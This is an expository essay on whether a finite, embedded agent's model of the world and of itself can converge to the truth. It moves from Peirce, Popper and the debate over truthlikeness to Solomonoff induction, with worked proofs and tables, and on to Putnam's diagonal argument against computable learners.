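# Can a Finite Agent's Model of the World, and of Itself, Converge to the Truth?

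## What it means for a model to approach reality

An agent's world model is whatever in the agent lets it predict what it will observe, including the results of its own actions. A chess player's grasp of the rules is a small world model, and a forecaster's equations for the atmosphere are a larger one. The agent's self-model is the part of its world model that describes its own structure, present state or next actions. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have all asked whether such models can converge to the truth when the agent has only finite memory and time.

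That question contains two claims. The first is that a learner's model can keep improving forever without becoming exact. The second is that an agent's model of itself may face limits that its model of everything else does not. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about his own brain to win. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the environment she is trying to understand and is computed by it. Because she is smaller than that environment, she cannot store a detailed and accurate copy of it, and any complete account of it would have to include her.

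Emmy might, however, be able to hold a short rule that generates the world, even though she could never hold everything it generates. A few lines of code can generate the digits of π without end, and a short rule might likewise generate an enormous world. Whether she could find the rule, know that she had found it, and work out its consequences in time are separate problems.

### Truth as the limit of inquiry

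The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce gave the classic statement of convergence in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), where he described truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was measuring the speed of light. One person studies the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results differ at first but converge as each investigator improves their method.

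In a passage quoted in Legg's *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (2014), Peirce later compared inquiry to calculating π. He hoped that the error of science would diminish indefinitely, as the error of 3.14159 does when someone works out more decimal places. No finite string of decimals equals π, so Legg takes the "end" of inquiry to be an aim rather than a finishing date. On that reading, Peirce's view is not open to the objection of Bertrand Russell, who doubted that the last man on earth, busy keeping warm, would hold wiser opinions than ours.

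Even if a learner eventually answers every question, there may never be a time when it has answered them all, just as everyone has a father but no man is the father of everyone. *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, by Kelly and Glymour, defines two mathematical standards based on this distinction. The stricter one requires a learner to arrive at the complete truth all at once. The looser one requires only that the learner settle each sentence in its language at some time, which can differ from sentence to sentence. A learner could therefore meet the looser standard without ever holding a complete true theory.

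Peirce was more optimistic than his argument allowed. He answered the objection that some facts are lost for good by saying it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that any clear question would resist investigation for ever. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, describes a case that counts against this view. An ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black, but a demon always keeps one white raven hidden behind her. However long she looks, she sees only black ravens, just as she would if there were no white one, so her observations can never distinguish the two possibilities.

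### Why "closer" needs a measure

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected to limits of inquiry on more basic grounds. As Legg reports, he argued that "nearer than" is "defined for numbers and not for theories". Measurements of the speed of light can close in on a value because, unlike Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, they are numbers. Yet in a passage that opens *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016), Karl Popper says he wants to be able to say that Einstein's theory may well be false but is still a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

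Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth, which he called verisimilitude. The true statements that follow logically from a theory are its truth content, and the false ones are its falsity content. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and more, without any extra false ones, or if A drops some of B's false consequences without losing any true ones.

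In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that this definition can never rank one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the full proof. Suppose A and B are both false. Since A is false, it entails some falsehood *f*. If A entails a truth *a* that B does not, then A also entails the false sentence "*a* and *f*", which B does not entail because it does not entail *a*. Now suppose instead that B entails a falsehood *g* that A does not. Then B also entails "if *f* then *g*", which is true because *f* is false. A does not entail this truth, because A entails *f* and would then entail *g* as well.

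The result is awkward. There are eight planets, and Popper's definition cannot place "there are nine planets" above "there are nine billion".

Later philosophers measured distance from the truth directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Tichý counted mistakes about basic features. Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" has one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" has three. A forecast that allows all eight combinations is true but uninformative, and those combinations have an average of 1.5 mistakes. On this measure, the false forecast with one mistake is closer to the truth than the true forecast that rules nothing out.

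However, the count depends on which features one treats as basic, a problem philosophers call translation variance. Someone could describe the same weather by asking instead whether it is hot, whether rain matches heat (hot and rainy, or cold and dry), and whether wind matches heat in the same way. Today the answer to all three is yes. "Cold, rainy and windy" gets all three wrong, while "cold, dry and still" gets only the heat wrong. This reverses the order of the two descriptions, even though both vocabularies can express exactly the same facts.

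### Scoring predictions

Learning theorists largely avoid this dispute by scoring a model's predictions. The probability a forecaster gives to tomorrow's thermometer reading is the same in either vocabulary.

A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes. We can represent the environment, the process that generates the observations, as a distribution μ over sequences of observations. μ gives every finite sequence a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of its possible continuations.

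A Bayesian learner begins with a set of hypotheses, each a distribution of this kind, and gives each a prior weight w, its share of belief before any data. After each observation, Bayesian updating multiplies every weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. If two hypotheses start with equal weights, and one gave rain a probability of 80% and the other 20%, then after rain their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A mixture predictor, written ξ, averages the hypotheses' predictions using the current weights. A learning problem is realizable when the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Otherwise the learner is misspecified. Any learner too small to hold the true model must be misspecified.

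Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. In base 2, it is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit for an event given probability 1/2, 3 bits for one given 1/8, and infinite for one given 0. The total loss over a sequence is also, up to rounding, the number of bits to which the predictor could compress that sequence.

KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the expected extra log loss from using one distribution when another is true:

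D(μ‖ξ) = Σ μ(x) log₂ [μ(x)/ξ(x)], summed over the outcomes x.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the learner's is zero only when the two agree. A learner that assigns heads a probability of 3/4 when the coin is fair needs about 0.21 extra bits per toss to encode the results.

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. A sequence is computable if some Turing machine can work out each of its terms in finitely many steps, and a distribution is computable if some machine can work out its probabilities to any accuracy. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, one that can run every other machine's programs. A very short program can produce a million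 ones, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can produce a million tosses of a fair coin. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, a mixture over everything a program could generate, is defined using these concepts.

### Four things that can converge

A learner can converge to the truth in at least four senses. Its predictions can converge to the true probabilities, which is what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, means by a reliable predictor. Its degrees of belief can concentrate on the true hypothesis. It can settle on the correct hypothesis as its best guess and never change it again. The internal structure of its model can come to match the structure of the thing modelled.

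An agent can come to predict its observations accurately without its beliefs converging to the truth. Lin's ornithologist soon predicts the colour of the next raven almost perfectly, whether or not a white one is hidden behind her. Her degrees of belief in the two hypotheses also settle, but in the ratio she started with. If she began by thinking "all ravens are black" nine times as probable as "there is a hidden white raven", she ends up 90% confident that all ravens are black, whichever is true.

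Structure is even harder to recover from behaviour. Clark Glymour asked whether neuropsychologists could work out how the mind's modules connect by comparing the responses of healthy people with those of people with brain damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) reviews his answer that no amount of stimulus-response evidence could distinguish between some possible architectures. Jeffrey Bub then showed that a complete record of behaviour does identify the modules under restrictive assumptions about how they connect. So a model can predict every response correctly and still be wrong about the internal structure, and the assumptions that rule out such models have to come from somewhere other than those responses.

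### Reaching the truth and knowing it

Someone calculating π gets closer to the answer but never writes it down in full. Other learners do reach the correct answer, though some of them can never be sure they have.

Suppose now that no demon interferes, so that any nonblack raven will turn up eventually. An ornithologist announces that all ravens are black as soon as she has seen one black raven, and takes it back only if she sees a counterexample. If all ravens are black, she is right from the first bird onwards, but she can never be certain, since the next bird might be white. In William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" to tell her she has found the truth. If a white raven does appear, she changes her answer and knows that the new one is correct. A sceptic who waits for proof does worse, because he never answers if all ravens are black.

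She also cannot say in advance how many birds will be enough. Lin points out that even in this easier problem, no method can guarantee the right answer by a fixed sample size, because the first white raven may appear arbitrarily late.

An inquirer can reach the truth even when no finite evidence could refute any of the hypotheses. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any finite record of swans is compatible with both, since the swans that don't fit might be the exceptions. An inquirer who switches sides whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour will still end up on the correct side and stay there, although she cannot tell which of her switches was the last.

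### An endless run of ones

A simple learner shows how much the choice of measure matters. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for predicting a source that emits ones and zeros. After n ones and no zeros, the rule gives probability (n+1)/(n+2) to another one. A Bayesian arrives at this rule by treating the source as a coin of unknown bias and spreading belief evenly over every bias from 0 to 1.

Suppose the source emits only ones, and the learner gives successive ones probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Its error after n ones is 1/(n+2), which approaches zero but never reaches it. The squared errors, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., add up to π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, but the log losses add up to log₂(n+1) after n ones, which grows without limit.

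| Ones seen | Error of the next prediction | Total squared error | Total log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.558 | 3.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.644 | 9.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.645 | 19.93 |
| without end | tends to 0 | tends to 0.645 | grows without bound |

The last two columns differ because squaring makes a small error far smaller, while log loss is roughly proportional to the error. Log loss equals KL divergence here because the true environment produces a 1 with probability 1 at every step. The learner has converged if convergence requires only a finite total of squared errors, but not if it requires a finite total log loss. Even so, the average log loss per observation goes to zero. A total of 20 bits over a million observations is 0.00002 bits per observation.

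The learner's beliefs also converge in some senses and not in others. From the first observation onwards, its probability density is highest at a bias of exactly 1, so the hypothesis it would select is correct. After 500 ones, it is more than 99% sure that the bias exceeds 0.99. But it assigns zero probability to a bias of exactly 1, because it started by spreading its belief evenly over a continuum. After a million ones, it puts the chance that the next million observations will all be ones at only about a half, and the chance that the run will never end at zero.

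Laplace's learner lacks a grain of truth, which is a positive prior weight on the true environment. Suppose a second learner gives half its prior weight to "always 1" and the other half to Laplace's rule. It gives any run of ones a probability of at least one half, so its total log loss on the run never exceeds 1 bit. After n ones, its belief in "always 1" is (n+1)/(n+2), and its error on the next prediction is 1/(n+2)². This error never reaches zero, though after a million ones it is only about one part in a trillion.

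## Solomonoff's predictor, a learner with unlimited computation

A learner that gives prior weight to "always 1" is prepared for an endless run of ones, but the next source might alternate between ones and zeros or emit the binary digits of π. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that gives some prior weight to every environment a computer program can generate. In any such environment, the expected sum of its squared errors stays below a finite bound, however long it runs. No program can compute its predictions exactly, so it describes what a learner could achieve with unlimited computation.

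### Building the mixture

The hypotheses are all the computable probability distributions over endless sequences of bits. They include "always 1", a fair coin, a coin that lands heads a third of the time, the digits of π, and a simulation of the weather with random disturbances. Restricting the data to bits excludes little, because a computer can store text, pictures and thermometer readings as bits.

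There are infinitely many of these hypotheses, so they cannot all have the same weight. Equal positive shares, however small, would add up to infinity. Solomonoff's mixture makes the weights shrink with the length of the program. A hypothesis ν gets the weight

w = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, in this case the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Each extra bit halves the weight. A hypothesis that needs 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth.

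These weights add up to no more than 1, as long as every program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. If we choose bits by tossing a fair coin, the tosses spell out any particular program of K bits with probability 2^(−K). They can never spell out two different programs, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer one. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

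*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) presents this choice of weights as combining two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, so every hypothesis gets a positive weight. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations, so hypotheses with shorter programs get more weight.

The mixture gives a string of data x the probability

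ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all the hypotheses ν.

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Bayesian updating gives the same answer. Data can make up for a long program. After ten ones, for example, "always 1" has given the data a probability of 1, while the fair coin has given it a probability of only 1/1,024. This shifts the odds toward "always 1" by a factor of 1,024, enough to offset ten extra bits of program.

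### Random bits on a universal machine

Feeding random bits to a computer gives almost the same predictor. The computer is a universal machine that reads its input and prints its output one bit at a time, and never erases what it has printed. Tosses of a fair coin supply the input, and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The input begins with a given 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts on average, and with a given 20-bit program about once in a million, so M is higher for outputs that have short programs. It is also higher for outputs that have many programs.

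A toy machine, far too simple to be universal, shows how this works. It reads its first two input bits and then behaves as follows.

| First two bits | What the machine prints |
|---|---|
| 00 | ones for ever |
| 01 | zeros for ever |
| 10 | a single 1, then nothing more |
| 11 | a copy of the rest of its input |

The output begins with a 1 if the input begins with 00, 10 or 111, so M(1) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. The output begins with 11 only if the input begins with 00 or 1111, so M(11) = 5/16. It begins with 10 only if the input begins with 1110, so M(10) = 1/16.

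In an ordinary probability distribution, the probabilities of 11 and 10 would add up to the probability of 1. Here they add up to 3/8, while the probability of 1 is 5/8. The missing 1/4 comes from the program that prints a single 1 and then nothing more. A distribution that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Universal machines always have programs that keep running without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all to remove them.

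In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) corrects for the lost probability by rescaling the predictions so that they sum to 1. After a 1, the toy machine is five times as likely to continue with 1 as with 0, so the rescaled probabilities are 5/6 for 1 and 1/6 for 0.

The last row of the table also shows how a machine that follows fixed rules can represent a random process. A program that copies random input prints fair coin tosses, and a slightly longer program could turn the same input into tosses of a biased coin.

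The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin connected the two constructions by enlarging the mixture to include semimeasures whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. A program can list this larger class, but no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else. As Hutter explains, the enlarged mixture and M never differ by more than a constant factor.

### The convergence theorem

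Suppose that a computable distribution μ generates the data. At each step, let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let q be the mixture's probability. The prediction error is the difference between p and q. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) ≈ 0.347 K(μ),

however many bits the source emits. The proof needs little more than the rules for logarithms.

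The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w μ(x), where w is the weight of the true distribution. A sum of this kind is at least as large as any of its terms, so

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x), and therefore μ(x)/ξ(x) ≤ 1/w.

This property is known as dominance. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ [μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log₂(1/w) = K(μ).

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss on x minus the total log loss of a predictor that knew μ from the start. So not knowing μ adds at most K(μ) bits of loss, on every sequence of any length. If the weights add up to less than 1, rescaling them to add up to 1 increases w and reduces the added loss.

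The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the extra loss on the sequence is the sum of the extra losses at each step. The expected extra loss at a step is the KL divergence between the true prediction and the mixture's. The sum of these divergences, averaged over the sequences μ might produce, is therefore at most K(μ) bits.

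It remains to turn divergences into squared errors. Pinsker's inequality, for a single bit, is

(p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × KL divergence in bits.

For the learner that gave a fair coin a 3/4 chance of heads, the squared error is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the right-hand side is about 0.072. The general case can be checked with calculus. With p fixed and the divergence measured in natural logarithms, the derivative of the divergence minus 2(p − q)² with respect to q is (q − p)[1/(q(1 − q)) − 4]. The square bracket is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. So the difference falls to zero as q rises to p, then increases, which means it is never negative. Applying the inequality at every step and adding up the results completes the proof.

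Papers state the bound in two ways. Solomonoff counts only the error in the probability of a 1. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, adds the equal error in the probability of a 0, so his bound for binary data is twice as large, K(μ) ln 2.

### A hundred-bit environment

Suppose the shortest program for the environment is 100 bits long. The expected total squared error is then at most 50 × ln 2, or about 34.7. A step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,470. For errors above 0.01, the limit is about 347,000 steps. A single run could exceed these limits, which apply to averages, but a sharper inequality that Hutter cites implies that the chance of more than 8,000 steps with an error above 0.1 is below 1%.

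If the environment is deterministic, the sum of the errors is finite, not just the sum of their squares. When the mixture gives the correct bit probability q, its error is 1 − q, which is at most −ln q. The sum of −ln q over all steps is the total log loss in natural units, which is at most K(μ) ln 2. For a program of 100 bits, the errors therefore total at most 69.3. By contrast, the sum of Laplace's errors on the run of ones, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit.

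A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters. A realistic environment might need millions, and the bound grows in proportion. The theorem can also greatly overstate how hard a problem is. Hutter considers a source that shows the same picture again and again, where the picture takes about a million bits to describe. The general theorem allows a total error of that order, although anyone who has seen the picture a few times will expect to see it again. A second theorem covers this case by limiting future errors to the length of the shortest program for μ that can use the data already seen, plus a small term for the number of observations. After the first picture, that program can be very short because it only has to repeat the picture.

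The guarantee limits the total error, but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff imagines asking a system many questions about algebra until its errors are small and then switching to linguistics, at which point the errors may well jump. The theorem still holds, because a source that covers both subjects has a longer program than one that covers algebra alone, and a longer program raises the limit on total error. But the learner doesn't know the program length K(μ), so it cannot tell how much more error the theorem allows.

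### Close, but never exact

Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink faster than 1/n on average, where n is the number of bits seen. Solomonoff concluded that the individual errors must also shrink this fast, but they need not. For example, if the squared error were 1/k² at step 2^k and zero at every other step, the total would be about 1.64, but the squared error at step 2^20, just over a million, would be 1/400, which is much larger than 1/n.

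Solomonoff's predictor, M, has late spikes of this sort. Suppose a source prints ones forever and M has seen n of them. For every program that has printed those n ones, there is a variant that runs the original until n ones have appeared and then prints a 0. The variant has to contain the number n, which takes K(n) bits, and a fixed number of bits for the extra instructions, so its weight in M is about 2^(−K(n)) times the original's. Since this holds for every such program, the probability of a 0 is always at least about 2^(−K(n)). Hutter also proved an upper bound of the same order, and the result extends to any computable sequence, where the wrong symbol always has a probability of order 2^(−K(n)).

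So the error on the next bit tends to zero but never reaches it. For most values of n it is at most about 1/n, because most numbers have no description much shorter than their digits. But some numbers, such as 2^20, have much shorter descriptions than their neighbours. Hutter calls these magic numbers, and M assigns a higher probability to a 0 at them. If each 1 is a sunrise, M considers the sun more likely to fail to rise on day 2^20 than on an ordinary day around then. These spikes in probability fade if the learner does not know exactly when the sequence began and has to average over the possible starting days.

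On a sequence of all 1s, M eventually predicts less accurately than a learner that singled out the right hypothesis in advance, because M must also allow for every describable way the sequence could depart from that hypothesis. The learner that put half its prior weight on "always 1" had an error of 1/(n+2)². Since K(n) is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, the error of M cannot fall faster than about 1/(n (log₂ n)²), which is eventually much larger.

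At the easiest numbers to describe, the error falls more slowly than any computable rate. This is because K(n) drops below every computable function f(n) that grows without limit, and does so infinitely often, however slowly f grows. If K(n) were never less than f(n), a program could search for the first n with f(n) at least 1,000,000 and print it. That n should take at least a million bits to describe, but the program is short because it needs only the rule for f and the number 1,000,000. The same contradiction arises for any such f if the target is large enough. So at infinitely many steps, the error is larger than even a rate such as 1/(log₂ log₂ n), which is still 1/10 at step 2^1024. The total error stays finite because those steps become extremely rare.

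M's belief in a true universal law converges even more slowly than its predictions of the next bit. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If the hypothesis is true and the environment is computable, M's belief in it tends to 1 with probability 1. But the remaining doubt never falls faster than the share of programs that produce a nonblack raven at some easily described future time, and there is always such a time ahead. This slow rate applies at every step, whereas the error in predicting the next bit is that large only at exceptional steps.

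Belief in the law does not rise steadily either. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine whose prior is split almost entirely among three sequences. Half the weight goes to an endless series of objects that are neither black nor ravens, a quarter to endless black ravens, and nearly a quarter to one black raven followed by nonblack ravens. Belief in the law "all ravens are black" starts at about 75%, since the first two sequences obey it. Seeing a black raven rules out the first sequence. Only about half the remaining weight then supports the law, so belief in it falls to about 50%. They prove that such drops happen infinitely often for M on any computable sequence that obeys the law, but only finitely often for the rescaled version of M.

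### What the theorem leaves open

A learner can predict well without identifying the true hypothesis. The hypotheses "always 1" and "always 1 unless a 0 appears, and always 0 after that" differ on what would follow a 0, but on an endless run of ones both predict every bit with certainty. The ratio of their weights therefore never changes, as with the ornithologist's two hypotheses about the hidden raven. Unlimited computation does not help, because no observation in that run favours either.

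Some differences between programs never enter the mixture at all. Suppose one program simulates planets moving round the sun, and another uses an elaborate table of circles round the earth to calculate exactly the same lights in the sky. For an astronomer who records only those lights, the two programs define the same probability distribution. The mixture therefore treats them as one hypothesis with one weight, and its forecast does not depend on which one describes the solar system. Hutter says explicitly that the aim of the theory is to predict the next symbol well, and he sets aside the problem of identifying a true or causal model.

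The theorem also assumes that the environment is computable. Hutter regards this as a weak assumption, because finding an uncomputable physical process would overturn a widely held view of what machines can do. Sterkenburg is less sure that anyone can evaluate the assumption, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

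The predictor can fail if the world is uncomputable. One example is a world that consists of a fixed, infinite list of bits with no pattern, such as endless fair coin tosses would almost certainly produce. The true environment gives each bit on the list a probability of 1, but the mixture's predictions settle near 1/2. Those predictions would be right if a fair coin were generating the bits, but because the list is fixed, they are wrong by about 1/2 at every step.

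Solomonoff's predictor does much better in some other uncomputable worlds. If a coin's bias is a number that no program can calculate, Laplace's rule still learns to predict the flips well. Laplace's rule is computable, so it has positive weight in the mixture, and by dominance the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. The same holds for every computable predictor on every sequence. Hutter gives a similar result for a true environment that is not in the mixture but is close to one that is. If the KL divergence between the two never exceeds a constant c over the whole sequence, the bound increases by c.

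### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. Neth (2022) illustrates this in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* with a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones forever", so a learner that used Python would predict that the next bit is probably a zero. But someone could design a language in which the second pattern is a basic command and printing zeros forever takes a longer program. A learner that used this language would expect a one.

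The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about words. He defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and blue otherwise. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for the next one. Green seems simpler than grue only to someone whose language has a word for green.

The standard reply starts from the fact that any universal machine can imitate any other by first loading an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most c bits. *Realism about the external world* (2026) concludes that the two machines' versions of M stay within fixed factors of each other on every string. So each version gives every computable environment a positive weight. The convergence theorem then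 applies to both, and in any computable environment both sets of predictions approach the true probabilities, and hence each other, with probability 1.

How long the predictions take to converge depends on the length of the interpreter. A 10,000-bit interpreter adds about 3,470 to the bound on total squared error. Interpreters can be any length, and Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor enough choice of machine makes the bound arbitrarily large. Convergence is also guaranteed only with probability 1. According to Sterkenburg, for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

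More seriously, the reply gives no reason to predict now that the next emerald will be green, even for the ideal predictor. After any finite number of green emeralds, some universal machine still favours blue for the next. Neth concedes the long-run agreement for the sake of argument, but contends that it need not hold when a computable approximation replaces the ideal predictor.

Hutter suggests starting the data with everything science already knows, which makes the string so long that the choice among reasonable machines has little effect on the next prediction. Goodman's machine still has to be excluded as unreasonable. Solomonoff accepts that the machine expresses prior knowledge and treats this as useful, because a researcher can give short names to concepts that seem likely to help, which shortens the programs that use them. *Realism about the external world* counts a result as a prediction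 of its theory only if it holds on every universal machine.

Averaging over all the machines does not avoid the choice, because we would then have to choose a weight for each machine. Young proved that this averaging produces exactly the same class of predictors as before.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends the predictor relative to a chosen starting point, which it calls an information vantage point. This is a universal computer with access to a given body of information. Relative to that starting point, another predictor can do better only to the extent that it already contains information about the particular data. The predictor is therefore hard to beat without building in such information, but only once everyone has agreed on the starting point.

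### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

The predictor favours short programs and provably converges, but Sterkenburg doubts that this shows a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. The proof of convergence relies on dominance, which requires only that the true environment have a positive weight. The predictions would still converge in every computable environment if the weights 2^(−K) were replaced with any other positive weights that add up to 1, even weights that favoured some very long programs over short ones.

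His second argument concerns the random bits fed to the machine. If they come from fair coin tosses, a program's probability depends only on its length, which suggests a preference for simplicity. But the bits could instead come from a biased coin that gives a 1 nine times in ten. A long program made mostly of 1s might then be more probable than a short one made mostly of 0s. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that this change does not alter the class of predictors obtained from all suitable universal machines. The same predictor can therefore be described with or without a preference for short programs.

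Defenders can answer that simplicity determines how fast the predictor learns, even if convergence doesn't require it. The bound on errors is log₂(1/w), so it shrinks as the weight w on the true environment grows. Hutter shows that if a short program can compute some other set of weights, the bound for those weights can be better than K(μ) only by a small constant. He adds that for most environments, no predictor can avoid a number of errors roughly proportional to K(μ).

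This answer is sound but limited, because it measures simplicity on a machine chosen in advance. Any weights over an infinite list must eventually become tiny, so every such learner learns some environments quickly and others slowly. For any such learner, one can design a machine on which the environments it learns quickly have short programs. The theorem gives no reason to think that the actual world is simple on the chosen machine, so it doesn't show that simple theories are more likely to be true.

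Sterkenburg also thinks the theory offers little practical guidance. He compares the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor with the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Any computable method counts as an approximation to the predictor on some universal machine. He thinks people who build learning systems would do better to study which assumptions their algorithms rely on and for what kinds of data those assumptions hold.

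## Putnam's sequence, a simple world that defeats a computable learner

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor, so no one could build it. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff published it, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it does no better than guessing. Anyone with the predictor's program can write out that sequence in advance, and it can be as simple as 1, 0, 1, 0.

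### A cleverest possible learning machine

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to construct an inductive logic. Carnap wanted rules for determining how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, just as ordinary logic has rules for determining whether premises entail a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* classes Carnap as an objective Bayesian because he focused on the initial probabilities a reasoner should hold before seeing any evidence.

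Putnam imagined objects arranged in order, each either red or not. If we write 1 for red and 0 for any other colour, the world becomes a sequence of bits, and Carnap's degree of support for "the next object is red" becomes the predicted probability of a 1. Putnam concluded in a radio lecture that a system of inductive logic is a design for a learning machine, and that the correct system would be the "cleverest possible" one (Sterkenburg 2018, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*).

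Putnam required such a machine to detect every computable pattern, meaning that after enough observations it always gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. He also required it to be computable, since otherwise no one could follow its method.

No machine can do both. Suppose a program computes the machine's predictions. If the machine gives a probability of more than one half that the first symbol is a 1, we make that symbol a 0, and otherwise we make it a 1. We then show the machine that symbol, use its next prediction to choose the second symbol in the same way, and continue forever. The procedure is mechanical, so the sequence is computable. Yet at every step the machine gives the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, so it never detects the pattern. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case by reversing the output of the method being tested.

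The machine sees every symbol in this sequence, whereas Lin's demon could hide a white raven for ever. Anyone with a copy of the machine's program can work out all the reversals beforehand, so the sequence doesn't have to react to the machine as it runs.

The sequence is also hardly more complex than the machine. Its generator needs only the machine's program and instructions for reversing the output. If the program takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take another 100, the generator takes 1,100 bits. By the convergence theorem, the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor on this sequence is then at most about 381. The machine's squared error is at least 1/4 at every step, so its total passes 381 by step 1,525 and keeps growing.

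### The sequence for Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 as (ones seen + 1)/(symbols seen + 2). If we make each symbol the opposite of the one the rule predicts, and choose a 1 whenever the estimate is exactly one half, the sequence begins like this.

| Step | Seen so far | Probability of a 1 | Symbol chosen | Probability the rule gave that symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
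| 1 | nothing | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

A child could continue this pattern, but the rule never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half. Its total log loss over the first 1,000 symbols is about 1,005 bits, slightly worse than the 1,000 bits lost by guessing with a probability of one half for every symbol.

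The rule's estimate settles on one half, which is the true proportion of 1s in the sequence. But the rule only counts symbols and ignores their order. Putnam writes that a system like this is "not 'clever' enough to learn that position in the sequence is relevant".

Carnap replied that an inductive logic need only cover laws of finite span, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. One of Putnam's examples was a law that puts red objects at prime-numbered positions, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. But alternation is a law of finite span, so Laplace's rule fails even by Carnap's standard.

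A better computable learner could meet that standard, at least for deterministic laws. Any such law produces a sequence that eventually repeats. A program can list all such sequences, and a computable mixture over the list will converge on each of them. The mixture's diagonal sequence therefore never starts to repeat. This was still not enough for Putnam, because he believed that scientists would discover the prime-number law if it were true.

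Adding the pattern that Laplace's rule missed fixes that failure, but the new learner fails on another sequence. Suppose a learner gives half its prior weight to "1, 0, 1, 0 and so on" and half to Laplace's rule. Its total log loss on that sequence never exceeds one bit. But the learner is still computable, so it has its own diagonal sequence, which runs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The opening 0 rules out the added hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule. Any computable learner can be improved by adding its diagonal sequence to the mixture, but the result is always another computable learner with a diagonal sequence of its own.

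### Predictions approximated from below

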